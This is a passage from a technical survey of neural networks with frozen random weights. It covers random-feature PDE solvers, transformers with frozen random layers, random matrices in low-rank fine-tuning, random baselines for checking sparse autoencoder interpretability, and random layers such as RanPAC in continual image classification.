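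Fast-moving waves cause trouble if time is treated as one more input. A wave travelling at speed β requires units whose time weight is about −β times their space weight, and a draw that uses the same range for both rarely produces a ratio of 40. Datar, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Fast training of accurate physics-informed neural networks without gradient descent*, found that random space-time layers failed completely above about that speed, as did physics-informed networks. Their alternative uses random units that depend only on position and lets the readout weights change over time:

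u(x, t) = Σⱼ aⱼ(t) s(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Substituting this into the equation and solving by least squares gives the rate of change of each aⱼ. Standard software then steps the readout forward in time. The relative error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even at a speed of 10,000, though a high-order finite element method was more accurate.

Nonlinear equations need an iterative solver. Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, contains the product of the solution u and its slope, so the conditions contain products of readout weights. This makes the problem nonconvex, and a solver can get stuck in a local minimum. Dong and Li's first method linearizes the equation around the current guess, solves a least-squares problem and repeats. It took 15 rounds and 9 seconds to reach an error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Their second method uses a nonlinear least-squares routine with occasional random perturbations to escape local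 minima, and reached an error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ in 28 seconds. For comparison, finite elements reached 4 × 10⁻⁶ in 51 seconds, and the deep Galerkin method reached 7.5 × 10⁻³ in about 30 minutes.

Random layers need many units to represent sharp fronts. In *Adaptive-Distribution Randomized Neural Networks for PDEs*, Yang and Wang (2026) solved a nonlinear equation on a square of side 1 whose solution falls from nearly 1 to nearly −1 over a distance of about 0.16. With 2,000 random units, the relative error was 0.0019 even after they tuned the weight range. Doubling the number of units reduced the error to 0.00006 but took 153 seconds instead of 29. Adding 300 local units to the original 2,000, at the points where the first solution violated the equation most, reduced it to 0.00003 in 39 seconds total.

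It is less clear how well random layers work in high dimensions. Dong and Li tested at most two space dimensions plus time, and Barron's worst-case lower bound for fixed units becomes exponentially worse as the dimension grows. Chen and colleagues recommend random features for low-dimensional problems and say that trained networks have solved equations in hundreds of dimensions. Datar and colleagues report that their frozen networks also work in high dimensions. Their result is compatible with Barron's bound, but it means that success depends on the particular solution being easy for the random units to approximate.

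### Choosing the distribution from data

A better distribution can put random units where the solution changes. Bolager, Burak and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling weights of deep neural networks*, build each hidden unit from two data points x₁ and x₂. For a unit tanh(w · x − b), the weights are

w = ln 3 × (x₂ − x₁)/‖x₂ − x₁‖², with b = w · x₁ + ½ ln 3.

The unit outputs −½ at x₁ and ½ at x₂, and crosses zero halfway between them. For x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5, w is about 11 and the crossing is at 0.45. A pair ten times farther apart would give a tenth of the slope. The spacing of the data points therefore determines the scale of the weights, so the user doesn't have to choose a range.

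The method draws pairs of inputs with probability proportional to ‖f(x₂) − f(x₁)‖/‖x₂ − x₁‖, where f is the target function, so it often picks pairs on either side of a steep change and almost never picks pairs on a flat stretch. Training still fits only the readout, but the hidden weights now depend on the labels.

Bolager and colleagues prove that, for targets in the Barron class, some network of this kind with D ReLU units has a squared error below about 3‖f‖²/D, where ‖f‖ measures how large the weights of an ideal network must be. The theorem shows that good pairs exist, but not that the recommended sampling finds them.

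When solving a differential equation, we don't know in advance where the solution is steep, so we can't use that to choose the first pairs of points. Datar and colleagues start with pairs drawn uniformly from the region. This still places every unit's centre inside the region, which an extreme learning machine's independent draws of weights and biases do not guarantee. For some problems, they then use the solution at earlier time steps to choose new pairs.

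Yang and Wang keep the random draw and learn only its scale. For a two-dimensional problem, they draw the weights once, multiply all the x-weights by rₓ and all the y-weights by r_y, and adjust these two numbers by gradient descent. At every step, they refit the readout by ridge regression. Because this readout minimizes the training objective, a slight change in it has no first-order effect on the objective, so the gradient depends only on how the features change. They then compute the solution with a final least-squares fit without a penalty.

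They tested this on an equation whose solution, sin(πx) sin(5πy), oscillates five times faster in one direction than in the other. All the random layers had 600 units:

| Method | Scales (rₓ, r_y) | Relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed network | none | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 146 s |
| Random layer, scales too large | (3, 20) | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.2 s |
| Random layer, scales from a frequency analysis | (6, 12) | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 s |
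| Random layer, best of five guesses | (0.8, 8) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 s |
| Random layer, evolutionary search | (1.42, 5.44) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.9 s |
| Random layer, learned scales | (1.31, 6.19) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 s |

Learning two scales cut the error of the frequency-based starting point by a factor of more than 700,000. But a good guess did nearly as well, and a user can try more than 20 guesses in five seconds. If the solution is unknown, the user could compare guesses by how well each satisfies the equation. Learning the scales should save more effort when there are many of them, or when they must change as the solution evolves.

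*Optimization of randomized neural networks for transfer operator approximation* (Tabish and Klus, 2026) applies a similar idea to transfer operators, which describe how probabilities or measured quantities evolve in a random or chaotic system. The operator's leading eigenfunctions describe the system's slow behaviour, such as a protein switching between folded and unfolded states. The readout again has an exact solution, this time from an eigenvalue problem.

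One small benchmark used a network with hidden layers of 256, 512 and 256 units and about 263,000 weights and biases. Tuning only two numbers, the scale of the weights and the scale of the biases, converged in fewer than 20 steps. When all the weights were trained instead, the network got stuck in a local minimum at a learning rate of 0.01 and diverged at higher rates, whereas tuning the two scales still converged at 0.5.

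For the simulated protein NuG2, described by 1,431 distances between parts of the molecule, the untuned random network gave a poor approximation, but the tuned one separated folded from unfolded states. Tabish and Klus did not compare run times systematically, so their results are stronger evidence for easier optimization than for faster computation.

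## Transformers with frozen random weights

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have trainable weights before their hidden layers that turn the input into vectors, and trainable weights after them that turn vectors into predictions. Researchers have frozen almost every part in between at random values, and the loss depends heavily on which part they freeze.

### The parts of a transformer

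A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. The embedding layer stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary. In simple designs, it also stores a vector for each position and adds it to the vector of the token there. The length of these vectors is the model's width. Each hidden layer then updates the vector at every position in two steps.

The first step, attention, moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn the vector h at each position into a query W_Q h, a key W_K h and a value W_V h. The current position and each earlier one get a score, which is the dot product of the current position's query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the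 total. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

Suppose an attention head has one row of query weights, (1, −1), and one row of key weights, (1, 1). The current token has the vector (1, 0), so its query and key are both 1. Two earlier tokens with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have keys 2 and 0. The attention shares are 67% for the first token, 9% for the second and 24% for the current one.

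The second step is a feed-forward layer, a network with one hidden layer that processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to its input vector. The output layer then multiplies the final vector by a matrix to score each token in the vocabulary as a possible next token.

### Training only the embeddings and the output layer

Zhong and Andreas froze everything between the embeddings and the output layer of two-layer transformers. They tested four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker in a list of up to 30 pairs, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether up to 60 parentheses balance. These are test accuracies in percent:

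| Task | Frozen layers, width 1,024 | Frozen layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Only the output layer trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 | 0.4 |
| Finding a value | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 | 27.3 |
| Parentheses | 100 | 87.3 | 100 | 92.3 |

For ten-digit addition, the wide network had about 104,000 trained weights and 25.2 million frozen ones. A fully trained LSTM of the same width got 53% on that task. The parentheses task is the weakest test of the four, since a transformer with a plain running sum in place of attention got 97% on it.

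The last column corresponds to an echo state network, in which only the readout is trained. On modular addition, this version fitted 48% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

Training the embeddings works better because they come before the random weights. If E is the embedding matrix and W is a frozen matrix in the first layer, the layer computes with the product WE, which training can change even though W stays the same. Embedding-only training is therefore a form of feature learning, but a restricted one, because the same E has to suit all the queries, keys and values of the first layer, and later layers have no trained weights of their own. In modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers on circles, as those of fully trained transformers do, which lets the network add numbers by adding angles.

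For some functions, even the embeddings can stay random. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt makes a fully random transformer reproduce a classical kernel estimator, which predicts the average of known answers weighted by similarity.

Transformers with only their embeddings trained memorize much less than fully trained ones. Zhong and Andreas trained networks of width 128 to store 262,144 arbitrary pairings, each containing 9 bits of information. The fully trained network recalled 80.5% of them and the frozen one 4.5%. The frozen network had fewer trained weights, about 263,000 against 660,000, and stored fewer bits in each, 0.41 against 2.88. At 2.88 bits per weight, it would have recalled about a third of the pairings.

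### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas call their explanation "subspace selection". A wide random network computes some function on each small subspace of its possible hidden vectors. Training the embeddings moves the inputs into a subspace where that function is close to the one the task requires.

To test this, they measured how much of the variation in the hidden vectors lay along its ten strongest directions. After the first layer of the modular addition network, the share was 64% with frozen layers and 22% with full training. If the variation were spread evenly over 1,024 directions, ten of them would account for about 1%. The ten most variable units accounted for only 3%, so the computation involves many units at once. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) instead used a mask to select random weights. It kept 70% of the weights in a single random layer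 on top of pretrained embeddings, and reached 79% and 91% of a trained model's accuracy on two language tests.

The variance measurements don't settle the question, because on the value-finding task the fully trained network's variance was more concentrated. A more direct test was to train the embeddings of a frozen network to imitate a smaller random transformer. The error rose sharply as the smaller transformer's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32, even though the frozen network was far wider.

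Modeling language takes many more directions than these tasks do. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a network of width 512 with frozen random layers and about 10 million trained weights reached a loss of 2.64, which is equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens. A fully trained network of width 32, with about 0.7 million weights, did roughly as well. The best fully trained network reached 1.35, equivalent to choosing among about 4 tokens. The frozen network wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together.

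Adding frozen layers didn't help either, and two layers gave a lower loss than four. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, attribute this to a known weakness of deep random networks, in which the vectors of different tokens become more alike with each layer. In their tests of ten-digit addition, embedding-only training reached 100% accuracy with two layers but 24% with eight. The average covariance between the final vectors of different tokens was about 25 times as large with 32 layers as with two.

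### Freezing attention or the feed-forward layers

Dong and colleagues also froze one component at a time and trained everything else. In one version, they froze the query and key matrices at their random values, and in another, the feed-forward layers. A third version, MixiT, replaced the attention shares with a fixed random matrix, so every input got the same mixture of positions.

| Measure | Standard | Frozen queries and keys | Frozen feed-forward layers | Random mixing |
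|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Memorization | 100% | 69% | 19% | 67% |
| Bits stored per trained weight | 2.98 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 2.18 |
| Wikitext, log perplexity | 2.78 | 3.07 | not reported | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | not reported | 4.08 |

A perplexity of N means that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among N equally likely tokens. If the logarithms are natural, freezing the queries and keys multiplied perplexity by about 1.34 on Wikitext (Wikipedia articles) and 1.12 on Fineweb-edu (educational web pages), while random mixing multiplied it by 2.6 and 2.8, respectively.

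Frozen query and key weights do much better than random mixing because the vectors they multiply still change during training. In the example above, suppose training moves the current token's vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Its query becomes −1 and its own key stays at 1. The attention shares become 9% for the first token, 67% for the second and 24% for the current one. The head now attends mainly to the second token, although none of its weights have changed. In a full network, such changes come from the trained embeddings and the trained layers below. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) makes the same point about frozen pretrained attention: "fixed projections do not imply fixed attention maps". In that experiment, trained scaling factors inside the attention layers also helped the patterns adapt.

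Dong and colleagues prove that one attention layer with frozen random queries and keys, followed by a feed-forward layer, can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the inputs so far. The theorem doesn't specify how many heads this takes. Random mixing can't adapt to the input, which explains why it fails to find a value when the right position differs from one sequence to the next. It did well on tasks without this kind of lookup, scoring 100% on ten-digit addition and 92.6% on classifying restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative, compared with 98.6% and 90.6% for the standard transformer.

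The frozen queries and keys made up only 66,048 of the network's 790,400 weights in the memorization test, or about 8%, so their success is weak evidence about how mostly random transformers perform. Freezing the feed-forward layers left about half the weights to train, and memorization fell to 19%. The paper's text swaps the bits-per-weight figures for this version and the version with frozen queries and keys, but multiplying out the accuracies confirms the figures in the table. The standard network stored at least 2.98 bits per weight; this is a minimum because it had already stored every pairing.

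### Larger models and a pretrained control

*Not all parameters are born equal* (2020), an early study of small networks, froze a transformer's embeddings, attention or feed-forward layers at random values, singly and in pairs, to find out which of them would be enough if trained alone. Its subtitle, "Attention is mostly what you need", summarizes the result.

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained models of about 500 million weights on up to 15 billion tokens. One variant used trained matrices to compute attention patterns from fixed random vectors, so the patterns were the same for every input. It kept over 92% of standard attention's average accuracy on seven language understanding tests, but guessing gets about 40% on these tests, so the figure makes the variant look better than it is. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fixed patterns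 were about 2 percentage points less accurate than patterns computed from the input tokens. Removing all exchange of information between positions reduced most scores to near chance.

Frozen pretrained layers make a useful comparison with frozen random ones, because both have the same shape and only one has learned anything. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, took six layers from the middle of Gemma 4 31B, an open language model, and froze them. A thin trained encoder fed them bit strings, which the model had not processed in pretraining, and a thin trained decoder produced the answers. The control was a frozen random transformer with six layers of the same width. The table gives the share of wrong bits at length 30, where guessing gives 0.5:

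| Task | Frozen random layers, two draws | Frozen pretrained layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.28 and 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Binary addition | 0.38 and 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Rule 90 | 0.47 and 0.49 | 0.25 |

Rule 90 makes each new bit the XOR of its two neighbours, and the random network's training loss on it stayed at chance level. Depth may be part of the reason, since embedding-only training had already failed at addition with eight random layers. But depth can't explain the result on a simulated robot arm that had to move cubes, because Bektursun used a single layer there. The pretrained layer succeeded 60% of the time, while the same layer with random weights succeeded 0.9% of the time.

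The 60% is an average of three runs: two peaked at 96% and 88%, and the third collapsed to zero. A published method for this task gets 74%. A small transformer trained from scratch also matched or beat the frozen Gemma layers on copying and on some lengths of Rule 90, though it failed at recalling stored items, which the frozen layers did well. So the control is good evidence that the pretrained weights matter, but much weaker evidence that freezing a large model beats training a small one.

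*Large Language Models* (2025), a study of physics data, placed a frozen language model between small trained connectors. Even with random weights, the frozen model gave a lower loss than a small network with about as many trained weights, though the pretrained version always did better than the random one.

### Random matrices in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new task. The usual way to save memory is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

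W′ = W + BA

For a d × k matrix W, B is d × r and A is r × k, with a small rank r, such as 16. A starts at random values and B at zero, so the model starts out unchanged.

Several variants freeze parts of the correction too. LoRA-FA freezes A at its random values, so A is a random projection of the layer's input and B is a trained readout. According to *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024), this loses little accuracy and reduces memory use by up to a factor of 1.4. *VeRA* (2023) freezes both matrices at random values, shares them across all layers and trains only two vectors that rescale their outputs. *LoRA-XS* (2024) replaces the random matrices with ones built from the top singular vectors of the pretrained W, and trains a small r × r matrix between them.

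For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and rank 16, the numbers to train are:

| Method | Frozen part of the correction | Trained numbers per matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 16.8 million |
| LoRA | none | 131,072 |
| LoRA-FA | A, random | 65,536 |
| VeRA | A and B, random | 4,112 |
| LoRA-XS | A and B, from the pretrained weights | 256 |

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters further with TinyLoRA. They wrote the small matrix of LoRA-XS as a sum v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …, where the P matrices are random and frozen and only the coefficients v are trained. All layers can share the same coefficients, so a model with billions of weights can have a single trained parameter.

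Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with only 13 trained parameters. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the way to the 55.2% reached by full fine-tuning. With 196 trained parameters, the average was 53.2%. Most of the gain from 13 parameters came from two competition tests with only 30 and 40 problems. The gain on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is uncertain because the paper's text reports a rise from 76% to 91%, but its results table lists a starting accuracy of 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one.

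With so few trainable parameters, supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the right answer, and the model has to store them all. A reward provides at most one bit per attempt, and that bit indicates only whether the answer was right.

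Training so few numbers doesn't require gradients. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tuned one to four TinyLoRA coefficients by repeatedly testing a setting on a batch of problems, fitting a statistical model to the scores so far and using it to pick the next setting. Across ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, this method clearly beat reinforcement learning on two Qwen models and roughly matched it on the others, with about 30% of the computation.

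Fixed random directions suffice here because the pretrained model already has most of the features it needs. In TinyLoRA, the random matrices only mix directions that pretraining found. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) restricted weight changes to a limited number of random directions and measured how many directions were needed for training to succeed, with and without pretraining. A small pretrained language model needed roughly 1,800 to 2,600 directions, equal to 0.43% to 0.62% of its number of adjustable weights. Small networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%. The tasks, models and success criteria also differed, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of pretraining.

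Gurung and Campbell (2026), in *Bi-Phase Training*, train a language model from scratch on a frozen random base by learning a low-rank correction and scaling factors for the rows and columns. Every so often they add the correction to the base and start a new one, so the base doesn't stay random for long. A model with 1.5 billion weights, about 0.5 billion of them trainable, averaged 52.8% on a set of language tests after 100 billion tokens, compared with 54.3% for full training and 51.3% for a method with low-rank corrections alone.

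### Random transformers as a check on interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes from its internal values. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a wide network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce another model's hidden vectors while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit responds to one recognizable concept. To score this, they have a language model write an explanation of when a unit is active, then measure how well the explanation predicts the unit's activity on other text.

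Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden vectors of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of copies with random weights. The automated interpretability scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

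Random weights can preserve structure already in the text. If a token's vector is a sum of a few components from a large set, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same few components in new directions. An autoencoder can then find an easily explained unit, such as one that responds to the word "trainers", without the underlying model having learned anything.

The trained and random networks did differ when Heap and colleagues recorded how many different tokens activated each unit. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented abstract concepts. In random models, most units responded to one token or a few at every depth. Earlier work had also found clear differences between the scores of trained and random models, both for one-layer language models and for models of chess games. So a high average score isn't enough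 to show that sparse autoencoders found something learned, but this doesn't mean they find nothing in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed at random either the directions its units represent or the patterns that activate them. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

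One of the three baselines is only partly random, because it lets each direction move as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stays at or above 0.8. In 2,304 dimensions, a direction within that limit can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This leaves room to learn a good deal, so the two baselines with fully frozen parts are stricter tests.

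## A random layer on top of a trained network

A network pretrained on millions of images turns a new image into a list of useful features. A user can often freeze the network and fit only a readout for a new task. Some researchers put a random layer between the frozen network and the readout, so that the random layer receives these features instead of raw pixels.

Researchers have tried this mostly in continual learning, where classes arrive in groups called tasks. A program might first get pictures of ten bird species, then of ten more, without access to the earlier pictures. At the end it has to tell all the species apart.

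### Why further training erases earlier classes

Suppose the current task contains only wrens. Gradient descent can lower the error by raising the wren score for every image, because the data contains no other birds for which a high wren score would be wrong. Changes to the hidden weights also alter the features that the readout weights for earlier classes rely on. In tests that presented one class at a time, plain fine-tuning ended at 10.0% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, which is no better than guessing.

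Freezing the network isn't enough if gradient descent still trains the readout. In a CIFAR-100 test in *FlyPrompt* (2026), a linear readout trained by gradient descent on frozen features ended at 23% accuracy, while the best method reached 87%.

### RanPAC

McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, fit the readout from running sums instead. Their pretrained network is usually a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and outputs 768 features. The method works as follows:

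1. On the first task only, train a small add-on to the pretrained network by gradient descent, then freeze everything. This step, called first-session adaptation, is optional.
2. Draw a 10,000 × 768 matrix W of Gaussian numbers once.
3. For each training image, compute the pretrained features f and the random features h = max(0, Wf).
4. Add hhᵀ to a running 10,000 × 10,000 matrix G, add h to the running total for the image's class, and discard the image.
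5. After each task, compute the readout A = (G + kI)⁻¹C, where the columns of C are the class totals. To choose the penalty k, try 17 values on a held-out fifth of the current task's images.
6. Assign a new image to the class whose column of A has the largest inner product with h.

G is the matrix HᵀH from ridge regression, and C is Hᵀy with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Step 5 is therefore a ridge regression on all the images seen so far. G takes 0.8 GB regardless of the number of images, and each new class adds 10,000 numbers to C. In longer-lived systems with wider layers, G becomes the largest use of memory, and *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (2026) focuses on keeping it within a memory limit.

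### The same readout in any order

G and C are sums with one term per image, so the order of the images doesn't change them. The readout after the last task is therefore the same as ridge regression would give on all the images at once, apart from rounding error.

Suppose there are two random features and the penalty is close to zero. Two wrens have features (1, 1) and (2, 2), and a robin has (0, 2). The sums give a wren readout of (0.6, 0), which uses only the first feature because the robin lacks it. Then a magpie arrives with features (2, 0). Adding its term to G changes the wren readout to (0.21, 0.21), which uses both features, and all four birds get the right label. This correction required no wren pictures because G and the sums already contained the necessary information from them.

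Two steps of RanPAC still depend on the order in which classes arrive. The program chooses k from the latest task, and adaptation uses only the classes in the first task. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC reached 92.4% when the classes came in 5 tasks and 90.8% when they came in 20, which left fewer classes in the first task. Without adaptation it reached 89.0%. Adaptation can also fail badly. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) reports that a network adapted on its first task scored 90.6% with 10 tasks but 3.4% with 20, and attributes the collapse to overly specialized features.

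### Accuracy with and without the random layer

McDonnell and colleagues tested seven image collections, most of them in ten tasks. The simplest method compares an image's pretrained features with the average for each class. The other columns use the ridge readout (final accuracy in percent):

| Dataset | Class averages | Ridge, no random layer | Ridge, random layer | Adapted, no random layer | Adapted, random layer |
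|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.2 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 77.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.3 | 54.4 | 58.2 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| CUB (birds) | 85.1 | 86.8 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 90.3 |
| OmniBenchmark | 73.1 | 73.1 | 78.2 | 74.3 | 79.9 |
| VTAB | 88.4 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| Cars | 37.7 | 62.2 | 66.0 | 73.0 | 77.5 |

The random layer adds 0.3 to 5.1 points without adaptation and 1.6 to 5.6 points with it. On Cars, replacing class averages with ridge regression adds 24.5 points.

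The random layer helped most on DomainNet, where it raised accuracy from 54.1% to 64.7%. Each DomainNet task brings a new style of picture, such as sketches or paintings, instead of new classes. The gain was smallest on VTAB, which has 1,796 training images, compared with about 410,000 in DomainNet. A readout with 10,000 weights per class probably needs a lot of data to help.

On all seven datasets, RanPAC also beat a "joint linear probe", a linear readout trained by gradient descent on all classes at once. The probe is a weak baseline. On Cars it got 51.7%, while ridge regression on the same features got 62.2%, so the probe's training must have been far from ideal. Fine-tuning the whole network on all classes at once is a better measure of what is possible, and it reached 86.6% on ImageNet-R and 86.9% on Cars, about nine points above RanPAC on each.

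The layer also has to be wide. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100 without adaptation, where the 768 pretrained features alone give 87.0%:

| Random units | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 71.6% |
| 400 | 83.9% |
| 1,250 | 86.8% |
| 2,500 | 87.7% |
| 5,000 | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | 88.8% |
| 15,000 | 89.0% |

Peng, Agterberg and colleagues (2024), in *LoRanPAC*, used random layers of up to 100,000 units and ran into rounding errors. The eigenvalues of their feature correlations ranged from about 10¹¹ down to 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 10¹⁶, which is about the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. Without a penalty, test accuracy collapsed once the smallest eigenvalues appeared. Discarding the smallest 5% of the singular values made the fit stable. A ridge penalty also helps, but they found RanPAC sensitive to the penalty's size, especially over long sequences of tasks.

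### Products of pretrained features

A linear readout can add up evidence from the pretrained features, but it can't respond to a combination of two features beyond the sum of their separate effects. A nonlinear random unit can. If the activation is a square and there are two pretrained features, a unit computes

(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂)² = w₁²f₁² + 2w₁w₂f₁f₂ + w₂²f₂²,

which contains the product f₁f₂. With enough such units, the readout can give each product the weight it needs. A ReLU unit mixes in products of higher order as well.

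McDonnell and colleagues compared pairwise products with random units on ImageNet-R, using only the first 100 pretrained features. Using all the pairwise products gave much better accuracy than using the features themselves, and random units gave most of that gain. Using the products directly is impractical for the full network, because its 768 features have 295,296 distinct products, counting squares, and the matrix G would take about 700 GB.

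Without the nonlinearity, even a very wide random layer did no better than no layer, and a random projection from 768 features down to 500 did worse. *Online incremental learning for audio classification using a pretrained audio model* (2025) also found that a random projection without the ReLU lowered accuracy.

The random layer can't recover information that the pretrained network has discarded. If two images have the same 768 features, they also have the same 10,000 random features. On top of ResNet50, an older convolutional network, the random layer raised accuracy on the bird dataset from 62.7% to 70.9% but lowered it on ImageNet-A from 36.6% to 35.5%.

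### Random features of raw pixels

In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested a method that uses no pretrained network. The method, RanDumb, computes 25,000 random Fourier features from the raw pixels. It keeps the average features of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and assigns an image to the class with the nearest average after correcting for the covariance. The averages and covariance are again computed from running totals, so the method processes each image once, stores no images, and gives a result that doesn't depend on their order.

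The competing methods learned their features while the classes arrived one at a time. The last column is a network trained on all the classes together, also in one pass over the data:

| Dataset | Random features | Best continual method | All classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.3% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.6% | 58.9% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.6% | 26.5% | 33.0% |
| miniImageNet | 17.7% | 14.9% | 25.3% |

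The random features did best on three of the four datasets. The same readout on raw pixels reached 41.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the random layer added 14 points. In other comparisons, the competing methods could store old images, and some did better than the random features when they stored enough. A network trained from scratch on 1,000 stored images reached 61.2% on CIFAR-10.

The result is a serious criticism of those training methods, which got less out of the stream of images than a fixed formula did, but it is only weak evidence against trained features in general. The last column also comes from a single pass over the same images, and on CIFAR-10 it is 18.6 points higher than random features, so the problem is training on one class at a time.

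Prabhu and colleagues write that random features recover 70 to 90% of the gap to joint training, but these percentages are ratios of accuracies. On CIFAR-10, for example, random features got 55.6% and joint training got 74.2%, a ratio of 75%. VAE-GC, the trained method they use to isolate the effect of learned features, got 42.7%, so random features close about 41% of the gap between VAE-GC and joint training.

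In a comparison within a single architecture, trained features clearly outperformed random ones. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) used linear readouts to locate people and animals in images, comparing the features of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, with those of the same network with random weights. The pretrained features explained 88% of the variance in position on average, while the random ones explained 41% for people and 17% for animals. Tuning the ridge penalty improved the random network's results, but a gap remained for animals.

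### When trained features fall behind

Jučas and Pan (2026), in *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning*, varied the number of tasks. Their method, CIRCLE, scans each image in four directions with random recurrent networks and fits a readout from running sums. EFC++ keeps training its network and tries to correct the stored statistics of old classes as the features drift. ACIL trains its network on the first task and then freezes it. The table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR-100:

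| Tasks | CIRCLE (random) | EFC++ (keeps training) | ACIL (frozen after first task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 52.7% | 40.7% |
| 20 | 45.3% | 42.1% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 45.4% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 45.3% | 16.4% | 14.0% |

The random features reach the same accuracy with few tasks or many, because their sums are the same however the classes are split. With 20 tasks, CIRCLE trained in 2 minutes and EFC++ in 98.

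The design of the random network mattered a great deal, as it did for random image filters. With 20 tasks, replacing the recurrent networks with a random ResNet-18 gave only 31.0%. The readout also mattered, since ridge regression with step-by-step updates reached 37.8% on the same features that gave CIRCLE 45.3%.

### Successors and stronger pretrained models

Most recent successors to RanPAC add some training around the random layer. *AnaCP* (2025) follows it with a second layer, computed by formula, that adapts the features to the classes. *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) draws random units in small blocks and keeps the blocks that best reduce the error on the first task. With 10,000 units and no adaptation, this selection raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 63.0% to 70.1%. The hidden weights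 are random, but the selection uses labels, as in May and colleagues' speech models.

Other work borrows the fruit fly's sparse random expansion. *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (2021) combines this expansion with updates to only some of the readout weights at a time. It found that both parts were necessary to prevent forgetting. In *FlyPrompt* and *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026), the random expansion is used only to choose which of several trained add-ons should process an image.

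It isn't settled whether better pretrained models make the random layer unnecessary. Prabhu and colleagues also applied their covariance-corrected readout to frozen transformer features, with no random layer, and compared it with an improved RanPAC. Both methods learned two classes in the first task, then one class at a time. The plain readout scored higher on three datasets, including Cars (67.1% to 57.3%), lower on three and the same on one. But RanPAC had also adapted its network to the first two classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random layer.

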